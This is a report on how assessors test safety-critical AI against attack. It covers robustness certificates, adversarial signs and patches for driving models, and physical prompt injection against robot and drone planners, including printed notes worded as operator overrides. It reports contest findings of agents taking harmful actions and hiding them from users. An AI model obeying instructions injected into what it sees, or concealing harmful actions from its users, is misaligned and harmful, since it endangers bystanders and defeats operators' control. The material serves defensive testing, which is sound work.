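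Cullen and colleagues complain that researchers test certificates on a few standard image datasets, seldom compare computing costs and write code that is far from ready for use. They accept that the verification competition shows how to make fair comparisons, though it leaves out smoothing. The competition also includes problems from industry, such as the aircraft-wear networks from Collins Aerospace. An assessor therefore has reason to ask for results on the actual prototype, with the time and hardware they required.

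Finally, they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, but answer that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit. They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees, which can become advertising, but give no examples of companies misled by robustness certificates. The danger is plausible, but clear wording would reduce it. "Certified against changes of up to 1.16 in ℓ2 distance, not against stickers" is much harder to misunderstand than "certified robust".

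### Using a certificate in a readiness case

Certificates are most useful for small networks whose inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can start from a hazard, such as an aircraft turning towards another one, and work out the distances, angles and speeds at which it could lead to a collision. They then list the advice that would be dangerous within those ranges and use a tool to try to prove that the network never gives it. A proof is better evidence of this, within those ranges, than any number of failed attacks on the network.

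The assessor should check that the ranges cover all the encounters in which the hazard can arise, and that they leave enough time for the advice to work. Gaps between the ranges need ordinary and adversarial tests, and so does any property the tool could not decide, unless the acceptance criterion treats it as a failure. Two independent tools should agree on the result, and the developers should repeat the proofs whenever they retrain the network. This is now practical for ACAS Xu, since the time limits for all 186 queries add up to six hours.

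The proof covers how the network responds to its inputs, which an attacker may be able to falsify. If a false signal places the other aircraft on the left when it is on the right, a verified network will give the correct advice for an aircraft on the left. The readiness case therefore needs separate evidence about the sensors and data links.

A certificate for an image model can support a narrower claim, for example that an intruder cannot alter the diagnosis by making very small changes to a hospital's scan files.

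## Inputs that carry instructions

Robust accuracy and certificates both assume that an attacker can change an image only by a limited amount. This assumption fails for machines that plan their actions with a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text. For example, a robot arm's model might receive a photograph of a table and the command "place a fruit in the blue basket", then produce a list of movements. Because the model can read, any text in the photograph becomes part of its input along with the operator's command, so instructions written on a sheet of paper on the table could redirect the arm.

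*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, describes power-grid agents that interpret an engineer's request in plain language, retrieve information and run simulation software. An attacker who could edit a file that such an agent retrieves might add a command to it. The survey found that systematic security testing of these agents is largely missing.

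### Why there is no distance to limit

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) defines prompt injections as instructions that a third party inserts into the data or environment an AI model processes, in order to manipulate its output or harm its user. An injection is indirect if it arrives through a source such as a web page, file or sign. Injections work because language models cannot reliably tell data from instructions, as *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) notes.

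Unlike a pixel attack, a written instruction works through the meaning of its words. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed two printed paper notes at the same spot on a robot's table. One read "Have a nice day!" and never redirected the robot's plan. The other was worded as an operator's override and succeeded in an average of 80% of trials across three models. The notes changed the picture by broadly similar amounts, so no limit on pixel changes can capture the difference in meaning between them.

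An injected instruction may also look ordinary to people nearby, since streets and warehouses are full of notices. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English could also redirect a driving model, so some bystanders might not understand the sign.

The correct response is harder to define too. A stop sign with stickers is still a stop sign, but a sign that reads "turn right" might mark a detour, advertise a car park or lead a car off a cliff. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a machine cannot simply ignore text. A car must obey a genuine "Road Closed" sign even if its passenger has told it to drive on. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, which would have earned it a perfect score on a test with only false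 signs, but it also followed only 3.7% of the legitimate warnings.

### Experiments on drones, cars and robot arms

Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that would make a model choose a particular dangerous action. They needed no access to the model's internals, but they assumed the attacker knew its task and standing instructions. They collected more than 100 images for three tasks and also tested printed signs on a small robot car. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action. The results for the first three tasks come from images that the search had not used.

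| Task | Setting | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | Simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car | Simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car choosing its next action | Street photographs with a sign added digitally | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
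| Robot car, sign on the vehicle blocking it | Hardware | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside its path | Hardware | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often made the dangerous choice even without an attack, and in the street photographs the sign raised the rate of dangerous choices by only about 18 percentage points. The signs caused nearly all of GPT-4o's errors.

These rates are based on the models' answers. For the robot car, Burbano and colleagues defined success as a command that made it drive forward and collide. But they describe testing the signs on photographs taken under different conditions, so the hardware figures probably count commands rather than crashes. A separate simulation followed a drone through its landing. The drone always chose the clear roof until they put a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris. With the sign there, it landed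 on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

Both the sign's wording and its appearance affected the result. In the landing task, the best wording in plain black and white fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the search also chose the colours. An assessor who tests only black-and-white signs could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

Samarakoon and colleagues used 20 plain notes in photographs of a real robot arm's workspace, but the arm never moved. An attack succeeded if the model's plan named the item and basket the attacker wanted. Over 5,670 trials, including those with a neutral note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The effective sample is smaller than the trial count suggests, because the 1,800 attack trials per model cover only 180 combinations of note, layout and command, each repeated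 ten times with the model's randomness set to zero.

Some notes also worked far more often than the averages suggest. Labels such as "Default fruit basket" never worked, but notes worded as system, operator or safety messages worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. The operator's override averaged 80% across the three models. Even if it always worked on GPT-4o and Gemini, it must have worked about 40% of the time on Qwen, whose overall rate was 5.0%. As with sticker patterns, assessors should report the worst result as well as the average.

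An injection can also spread between machines. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested a team of household robots in a simulated kitchen, with five runs for each kind of injection. They measured success by which of the attacker's actions the simulator carried out. A single call to the language model planned the whole team's actions, and text aimed at one robot could change what the others did. Planning for each robot separately reduced the problem but did not remove it. The simulated robots could not read signs, so the experimenters inserted the text directly into the robots' observations, whereas a robot using a real camera would sometimes misread it.

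Robots of this kind are also vulnerable to meaningless patterns. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a patch that attacks a model that turns pictures and commands directly into movements. On a standard set of robot tasks, the attack always succeeded when its designers had full access to the model, and a physical version succeeded 79.3% of the time without that access. The figure for a harmless patch was 39.5%, so part of the effect came from having any patch in view. On a real robot arm, the printed patch stopped the task, which resumed when someone removed the patch. These robots therefore need prompt injection tests as well as patch tests.

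Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may resist such attacks better. The results show that the weakness can be severe, but an assessor needs figures for the model used in the prototype.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack's success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o and 0.3% on Gemini. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate call cut it to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini. Covering all text in the picture before the model saw it cut the rate to zero. But they had not designed any of the notes to overcome these defences, and covering all text would also stop a robot from reading text it needs, such as a medicine label.

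Chang and colleagues tested a filter that removed all embedded instructions on an image-editing agent. It blocked every misleading instruction, but also every legitimate warning. They proposed using one model call to list the text in a picture, another to judge whether it is a genuine warning, and a third to plan. With this design, misleading instructions succeeded less than 6% of the time against seven kinds of text attack, and the agent still followed more than 80% of the legitimate ones. However, the extra calls may take too long for a moving car, and attacks using pixel noise optimised with full knowledge of the underlying model still succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases.

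As with image classifiers, attackers who adapt to a defence have usually overcome it. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences for language models, including some against prompt injection, and its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that only reworded or marked the model's input, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) found similar but smaller failures. A filter that had blocked every fixed attack let 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeed. Some defences built into the system around the model still gave protection.

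*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, over more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but searching an answer for a known secret is easier than deciding whether a robot's next movement is safe.

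Even a low attack success rate may be too high for safety-critical use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models acting as software agents. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have an even chance of at least one success in 139 tries. Real attackers would probably need more tries, because the contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, unless the attackers could practise on the same model first.

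### Testing what an injected command can do

Assessors should assume that some injection will eventually work and find out what the model could then do. They can start by listing every action the model can command, including doors it can open, files it can change and other machines it can direct. Developers should remove any permission the task does not require. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend this for power-grid agents, along with separate authorisation for actions with serious consequences.

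The testers then need to know whether limits outside the model hold. They don't have to find a working sign for this. They can disconnect the model and send harmful commands to the rest of the machine themselves. An injection can act only through the model's output, so this test also applies to signs that nobody has thought of yet, provided that the testers try the right commands and sequences of commands. For an invented hospital delivery robot, they might include these:

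| Injected command | Limit outside the model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at full speed towards a person | A speed limit set by a separate distance sensor | Command full speed with a dummy at several distances |
| Grip as hard as possible | A force limit in the motor controller | Command maximum force on a gauge |
| Open a restricted ward | Staff approval, checked by the door system | Request entry without approval, then with a forged approval |
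| Put a medicine in the wrong drawer | A barcode check at the drawer | Command a series of wrong deliveries |

Limits on speed and force do not stop an action that is harmful only in context, as in the medicine example or when a drone lands gently on a roof full of people. The developers therefore need a check on the destination that does not depend on the text that misled the planner. When Samarakoon and colleagues had the same model check its own plan, the check used the same photograph. The remaining failures on Gemini mostly involved notes worded as safety or calibration messages.

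Robot designers already place safety filters between planning software and motors. Some filters block movements that would take the robot outside a safe region, and others hand control to a simpler, verified controller. According to Al-Refai and colleagues, developers rarely report how often the planner proposes something unsafe, how well the filter works in unfamiliar conditions, or whether a safe fallback exists when both planner and filter are uncertain. An assessor should ask for this information before allowing a model to control the machine directly.

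Testers should also record attempted and completed actions separately, as Nagaraja and colleagues did. If a robot tries to break a cup but fails because its command was badly formed, the cup survives only by luck. The next model may write better commands, so a failed attempt should count in the system's favour only if a deliberate limit stopped it.

A good average score should not make up for a breached limit. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes a readiness index that combines four scores as a geometric mean, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. But three scores of 95 and one of 40 would still give about 76.5, so the index also has "hard blocks" that prevent release whatever the average, for example when an agent uses a tool in a way that breaches its limits. Bousetouane works for the company behind the index and tested it on healthcare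 and finance agents, not on machines, but the rule also suits a robot that exceeds its force limit.

### A shared test suite

Al-Refai and colleagues propose one adversarial test suite for power grids, robotics, communication networks and high-performance computing. A common program would introduce faults, adversarial changes and corrupted measurements, and each field would add its own modules. No such suite exists yet. They note that results for a grid-dispatch agent and a drone planner currently have no common unit of evidence.

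The fields have a similar structure. A grid agent passes calculations to engineering software, a robot's planner passes movements to a controller, and a network agent turns an operator's request into settings. In each case, testers could inject instructions and count how many unauthorised actions get past the last check. Sharing the test program and record format across fields would save work and make omissions easier to see.

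Comparing the resulting risks would be much harder. A robot may have milliseconds to reject a command, while a grid operator may have seconds or longer. An engineer can often reverse a bad network setting but cannot undo a collision. Even if 1% of injected commands got through in both fields, the danger could differ greatly, so each field would have to estimate the harm separately. The nearest precedent that Al-Refai and colleagues cite, α³-Bench, combines measures of safety, robustness and efficiency, but only for drones.

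A fixed suite would also go out of date as developers learned to block its attacks. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter for this reason. A shared suite could therefore be only a minimum test, as AutoAttack is for image classifiers.

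## From a wrong output to dangerous behaviour

A fooled model can hurt someone only if the rest of the machine acts on its error. A car whose detector misses a stop sign in most camera frames may still stop at the line every time. Another car may brake hard in a clear lane because its software misplaces a nearby vehicle by half a metre. An assessor therefore has to find out how the software that uses the model's output responds when that output is wrong.

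### From the camera to the brakes

In a typical self-driving car, the picture of a stop sign passes through several stages:

1. Detection: a model looks for signs, vehicles and people in each camera frame.
2. Tracking: the software links detections from successive frames, so that an object missed in one frame does not vanish.
3. Fusion: the software combines the camera's results with other sources, such as laser scans, a map or data from other cars.
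4. Prediction: the software estimates where moving objects will go next.
5. Planning: the software chooses a path and speed, for example a stop at the line.
6. Control: the software turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The car's movement then changes what the camera sees. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, usually in a simulator, while an open-loop test replays a recording that the car's output cannot change.

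Tracking can cancel many of the detector's errors. A tracker usually registers an object after detecting it in a few consecutive frames, and drops it after a number of consecutive frames without a detection. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the settings of different trackers. The one in Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu, drops an object after 6 missed frames, while one from a research paper drops it after 40. At 20 frames per second, 40 frames last two seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres. If stickers hid a sign in 60% of frames, with each frame independent of the others, the chance of six misses in a row would be about 5%, and the chance of 40 in a row about one in 750 million.

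The distance at which the errors occur also matters. A car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. The attacker has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is that close. After that, detecting the sign makes little difference, because the car can no longer stop in time.

### Working back from the harm

Engineers use hazard analysis to identify which wrong outputs matter. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes a common method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts work backwards from a loss, such as a death, to the conditions that could lead to it and the requirements that would prevent them. They also list unsafe control actions, which are commands or missing commands that could create a hazard.

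For the sign reader, the loss might be a death at a junction. The hazard is that the car enters the junction while another vehicle is crossing, and the unsafe control action is a failure to brake in time. The outputs that matter are therefore those that don't lead the planner to brake until the car is too close to stop. Misreading the stop sign as a speed limit could delay braking in this way. An accuracy test would also count it as an error if the system read the sign as a red light, but the car would still stop.

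Engineers doing an ordinary hazard analysis may dismiss a combination of errors as too unlikely, although an attacker could cause it on purpose. *SAMD* (2026) describes STPA-Sec, an extension of the STPA method that includes attacks among the possible causes. Engineers have applied it to self-driving vehicles and medical devices. For a device that reads scans, the loss might be a delayed cancer treatment, and engineers would ask who could alter a scan between the scanner and the device.

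Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, turn the results of a hazard analysis into something testers can count. They define a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving situation together with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left may pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle if its detector misses it for several frames, but missing a distant vehicle may be harmless. A test could therefore count how often the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames, instead of averaging its errors over all vehicles and distances.

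Their method estimates the risk of a crash from how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur in it, and how often the two together end in a crash. An attacker can make the errors more frequent. Suppose the dangerous pattern of errors occurs by accident in one left turn in 100,000, but in half of left turns when the oncoming vehicle carries a particular poster. The accidental rate would then greatly understate the risk from that vehicle, so the assessor needs a separate estimate based on the rate under attack.

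### Missed signs and missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a car run the signs. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from the driving lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often four detectors missed them. Then they ran a tracker, planner and controller in a simulator and deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. They ran each attack ten times at each speed: 25, 30 and 35 mph.

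The original attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the distances, but the simulated car never crossed the line. Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned some of the attacks for the whole system. The table compares the results for three detectors.

| Detector | Original attack: sign hidden | Original attack: car ran the sign | Redesigned attack: sign hidden | Redesigned attack: car ran the sign |
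|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The table leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes ran an unaltered sign. The 10% result for YOLO v5 needed an extra adjustment to the attack.

The measurements for YOLO v2 help explain why hiding the sign in 71.2% of frames had no effect on the car. Five of the nine distance bands in the average were beyond 20 metres, where the attack appeared to work in almost every frame, but the detector could not find an unaltered sign at those distances either. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. Most of the attack's apparent success was therefore due to the detector's limited range.

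The redesigned attack concentrated on the distances between the point where the detector can first pick up a sign and the point where the car must brake. It also gave more weight to small images of the sign, because a car approaching at a steady speed spends more time far away than close up. The share of frames in which the sign was hidden rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, but the average rate of missed stops in the table rose from zero to about 70%. A developer who had tested only the original attacks would have wrongly concluded that the rest of the car made up for the detector's weakness.

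The zero success rates also depended on strong braking. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 never succeeded when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. When braking was limited to 3.4, the car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. An assessor should therefore repeat such a test for a loaded vehicle on a wet road.

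Even the original attacks were dangerous when the object was a person. In simulations with a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs with the original attacks and 82% with the redesigned ones.

The simulator deleted detections independently in each frame, whereas real misses tend to cluster. A tracker drops an object only after several misses in a row, so the simulation may have underestimated how often the attacks would succeed.

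### Traffic-sign readers in four production cars

Many ordinary cars read traffic signs with a camera and show them on the dashboard. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four such cars. They name five models (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson) but, to protect the manufacturers, do not disclose which four of them they tested or which car gave which result.

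One car could read stop signs, two could read speed limits, and one could read both, which made five functions to attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues used three attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including one by Eykholt and colleagues. They had no access to the cars' models, so they designed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of function, attack and substitute. The team rebuilt the attacks because their developers had not released the code. When the team checked the rebuilt attacks, two succeeded about as often as the originals, and the third succeeded more often.

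The team drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, with three runs for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign, since a new limit applies only from that point. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

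Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs. Both targeted the stop-sign function of the car that could read both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

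The low average would not help the owner of the vulnerable car, because two of the six patterns hid stop signs from it every time. The decision about each car should therefore rest on that car's worst result. For the other cars, three failed runs cannot rule out an attack that works occasionally.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory for signs had made many of the attacks fail. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited, and drove the car past where it had been. After 60 seconds, the longest wait in the experiment, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for three seconds at most. These cars apparently stored the sign with its position and cleared it only after passing that point.

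Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six patterns and the vulnerable car had it. The low speed may also have protected the cars. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so at the lower speed its sign reader has many more chances to detect the sign.

### Hiding a sign and faking one

A sign reader with memory needs to detect a sign only once. An attacker trying to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could store it, while an attacker trying to make the system report a false sign needs to succeed only once.

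Suppose there are ten such moments and each is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign with a probability of 0.9 at each moment hides it throughout with a probability of:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A much weaker attack, which makes a false sign appear with a probability of only 0.1 at each moment, succeeds at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Real moments are not independent. If they all had the same outcome, the chances would be 90% for hiding and 10% for faking. The true figures probably lie between these and the figures for independent moments, so testers need to measure whole approaches to a sign, not only single frames.

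Few researchers can afford a fleet of cars, so Wang, Xie and colleagues proposed formulas that estimate the effect of memory from tests on a detector alone. They divide the approach into n distance bands and measure the attack's success rate in each. For a hiding attack with success rates f₁ to fₙ, the estimate is:

system-level hiding rate = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)ᵏ

For an attack that fakes a sign, with success rates g₁ to gₙ, it is:

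system-level appearing rate = 1 − [(1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂) × … × (1 − gₙ)]ᵏ

In both formulas, k = d / (n × v × t), where d is the distance from which the detector can see a normal sign, v is the car's speed and t is how long the detector must see the sign before the car stores it. The car has d / (v × t) chances to store the sign, so k is the number of chances in each of the n bands.

For example, Eykholt and colleagues' attack had success rates of 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% in six bands covering 30 metres, an average of 56.8%. At 25 mph, if the sign reader needs one second to store a sign, k is about 0.45 and the system-level rate is about 11%. If it needs half a second, the rate falls to about 1%. The low success rates at close range pull the system-level rate down, however well the attack works far away.

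Averaged over a range of speeds and storage times, the estimate for this attack was 6.6%. The estimate for a second attack fell from 47.5% to 5.2%. The paper's introduction describes attacks rated at about 50% to 90% falling to 6.6% or less, but the strongest of the three fell only from 87.1% to 45.1%. These figures come from white-box tests. For transfer attacks, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars. This supports the formula only modestly, because one of the cars had no such memory and all of them moved much more slowly than the formula assumed.

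Memory can also change which of two attacks is more successful. One research group published both a hiding attack and an attack that fakes a sign. Averaged over frames, as is usual, the hiding attack was about three times as successful in white-box tests. But the estimated system-level success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking.

Later road tests support the concern about false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports testing two commercial cars with pictures designed to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs, even though the testers cleared the car's memory after each one. These runs tested only the display, so they do not show how a car would drive. In a separate simulation, the car stopped needlessly for a false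 stop sign of the new design in all ten runs, but never for older false signs. In a road comparison, a detector recognised one of the older signs from only about 15 metres away, compared with 30 metres for the new design, so the car had less time to react to the older sign.

### Errors that later stages block or enlarge

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs in a simulator without changing their code. They had full access to each program's vision model but not to the rest of the program. A patch on the road stopped the car with all three programs. Patches meant to steer the car out of its lane also fooled the models, but the car stayed on course.

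In two of the programs, a rule compared the direction the model chose with the GPS route and used the route if the two differed too much. When Wong and colleagues disabled this rule in one program, the patch steered the car out of its lane. In the other, the car still followed the road, probably because its controller smoothed the steering. Such rules are useful safeguards, but these patches were not designed to get around them. The rules also depend on a GPS signal that someone might falsify, and they did not prevent the unnecessary stops.

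Later stages can also enlarge an error. Some cars under development share sensor data by radio, so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls one of these cars and sends false data to another. The false data shift the apparent position of a nearby vehicle by at most half a metre per frame. The receiving car's tracker registers a series of these shifts as sideways movement, and its software then predicts that the vehicle will change lanes. In tests on existing driving data, tracking errors of about 1.4 metres typically grew into prediction errors of 3 to 5 metres.

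In a closed-loop simulation, this attack made the victim brake for no reason on 9 of 12 roads, losing about half its speed within a second on average. In ten other runs, the attacker made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside the lane, and the victim braked late in four of them.

A limit on the size of single errors would not prevent this, because the danger comes from a series of small errors in the same direction. Salay and colleagues cite the example of a requirement that a detector locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. Each of the attacker's shifts could meet a similar requirement for vehicles. Zhang and colleagues used academic software, and their attack needs a suitable vehicle near the victim, so the rates may not apply to commercial cars. But a developer whose car accepts data from other vehicles should test sequences of errors as well as single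 ones.

### What a system test should record

A system test should compare attacked runs with otherwise identical runs without an attack. The main measures are:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Violation or collision rate | Share of runs in which the car hits something, breaks a traffic rule or leaves the road |
| Loss of safety margin | How much closer the car comes to an accident than it does without the attack |
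| Time to detect | Time from the first dangerous output until a monitor or a person recognises the problem |
| Recovery | Time until the car is driving safely again, and whether it needs help |
| Fallback success | Share of dangerous errors after which a backup brings the car to a safe state |
| False alarms | Unnecessary braking and stops per hour, with and without an attack |
| Operator response | Share of dangerous errors that a person corrects in time, and how safely |

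Testers need runs without an attack for comparison because some systems drive badly anyway. *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes a driving model that often left the road even without an attack. In some runs the attack replaced one failure with another, so the total number of failures could hide its effect.

Testers also have to check that the attack reached the system and influenced it. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) counts a collision as attack-associated if either vehicle was following a command based on a falsified message when they collided. As the paper points out, this does not prove the attack caused the collision. Repeating the run with the same traffic and a truthful message would give better evidence.

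Violations differ in severity. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) records collisions, departures from the road, deviations from the route and long standstills separately, and treats a standstill as a minor disruption. That is reasonable on a quiet street, but a car that stops on a motorway or a railway crossing is in serious danger. The hazard analysis should weight each outcome according to where it happens.

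#### Safety margins and recovery

A car can avoid a collision by luck, so testers should record how close it came to one. The usual measure is time to collision, the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In Zhang and colleagues' late-braking cases, time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5, and to 0.1 in the worst case.

For a stop sign, testers can calculate the deceleration a car needs to stop at the line by dividing the square of its speed by twice the remaining distance. At 30 mph, a car that starts braking 40 metres away needs about 2.2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres it needs 4.5, and at 10 metres it needs 9.0, well above the 6 that Wang, Luo and colleagues treated as hard braking. If an attack delays braking from 40 metres to 20, the car can still stop at the line, but it has lost much of its margin for a wet road or worn tyres.

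A monitor has to detect an error early enough for the system to respond safely. Suppose a car at 35 mph is 50 metres from a stop sign that its detector has missed. It needs about 20 metres to stop, so it has less than two seconds to discover the error and start braking. A monitor that takes three seconds would be too slow here, even if it caught every attack.

Recovery, the car's return to normal operation, can take much longer than the attack, as it did when protesters stopped robotaxis with traffic cones. A car that accepts a false speed limit may drive too slowly until it reads the next sign. *AD²* (2026) records a failure when an obstacle blocks the car for more than 180 seconds, but testers should also record how long recovery took and whether staff had to intervene.

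#### Fallbacks and false alarms

A fallback is a backup that takes over when the main system fails, such as an emergency brake with its own sensor. Its success rate should count as failures the cases in which it was needed but never switched on. Suppose a fooled model makes a dangerous driving decision in 50 runs, and the fallback switches on in 30 of them and brings the car to a safe stop in 27. The developers might report a success rate of 90%, but the fallback worked in only 54% of the runs that needed it.

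Safeguards may also interfere with one another. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found conflicts between safety mechanisms at different levels and called for better coordination. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal such conflicts, so at least some tests need all of them switched on.

Making a monitor more sensitive usually produces more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' defence detected 58% to 84% of their attacks on simulated traffic data when set to raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. If a car ran this check ten times a second and braked at every alarm, it would brake unnecessarily about 1,800 times an hour. Developers could require several alarms in a row, but that would delay the response to a real attack.

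Unnecessary braking is a hazard because a following driver may not react in time. An attacker can cause it with a false stop sign or speed limit. Testers should therefore include following traffic in the simulation and count rear-end collisions. Otherwise, a car that brakes at the slightest uncertainty might get a perfect score for stopping at signs.

#### A person as the fallback

In many cars, the driver is the fallback. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) simulates a driver who acts 2.5 seconds after an alert or a visible anomaly, which it gives as the average reaction time. Even an average driver may be too slow when an attack hides a stop sign. A car braking gently from 35 mph, at 3.4 metres per second squared, has to start about 36 metres before the stop line. Until the car fails to brake at that point, a driver who relies on it has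 no reason to suspect a problem. In the next 2.5 seconds the car travels 39 metres, so it crosses the line before the driver touches the brake. An attentive driver who has seen the sign could act sooner, but many people buy such systems to pay less attention.

In simulations in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches* where the driver was the only safeguard, a quick reaction did not always prevent an accident. When the attack affected steering, drivers who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, and those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. When it affected the measured distance to the vehicle ahead, the figures were 53% and 42%. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which a patch on the road surface made a car leave its lane within the driver's reaction time.

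Reaction time also doesn't fully measure how the driver responds. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), researchers also record steering, braking, sideways acceleration and the distance to obstacles after a driver takes control, because someone who grabs the wheel quickly may still misjudge the situation. Many takeovers happen without a request from the car, so a test in which a warning always sounds would be too easy. Testers should use drivers who do not know when the attack will come, and let them drive without incident long enough to start trusting the system.

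## Why laboratory results differ from results in use

An attack's measured success under test conditions can differ from the risk it creates under operating conditions. Published attacks that hide traffic signs worked about half the time in laboratory transfer tests, but only 6.67% of the time on production cars, so the laboratory results overstated the danger to most of those cars. Laboratory results can also understate the danger, for example when researchers test only one sensor or one kind of attack.

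Suppose testers with full access to a car's sign-recognition model design a sticker that fools it in 90% of laboratory trials. An outsider who has to design the sticker using a substitute model might succeed in 35%. If the light and viewing angle allow the sticker to work on only half of all approaches to the sign, the rate falls to 17.5%. If the car's map or memory then prevents four out of five missed stops, the car misses the stop on 3.5% of approaches.

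An adversarial sticker on a stop sign stays there as many cars pass. If 50 cars of the same model approach it, each with an independent 3.5% chance of missing the stop, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.965⁵⁰, or about 83%. The risk also depends on how often people put up such stickers and how much harm a missed stop causes, and laboratory tests do not measure either of these.

### Five sources of difference

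In white-box tests, the attacker has access to the model's internals, so the results usually overstate what an outsider can do today, unless the developer has published the model.

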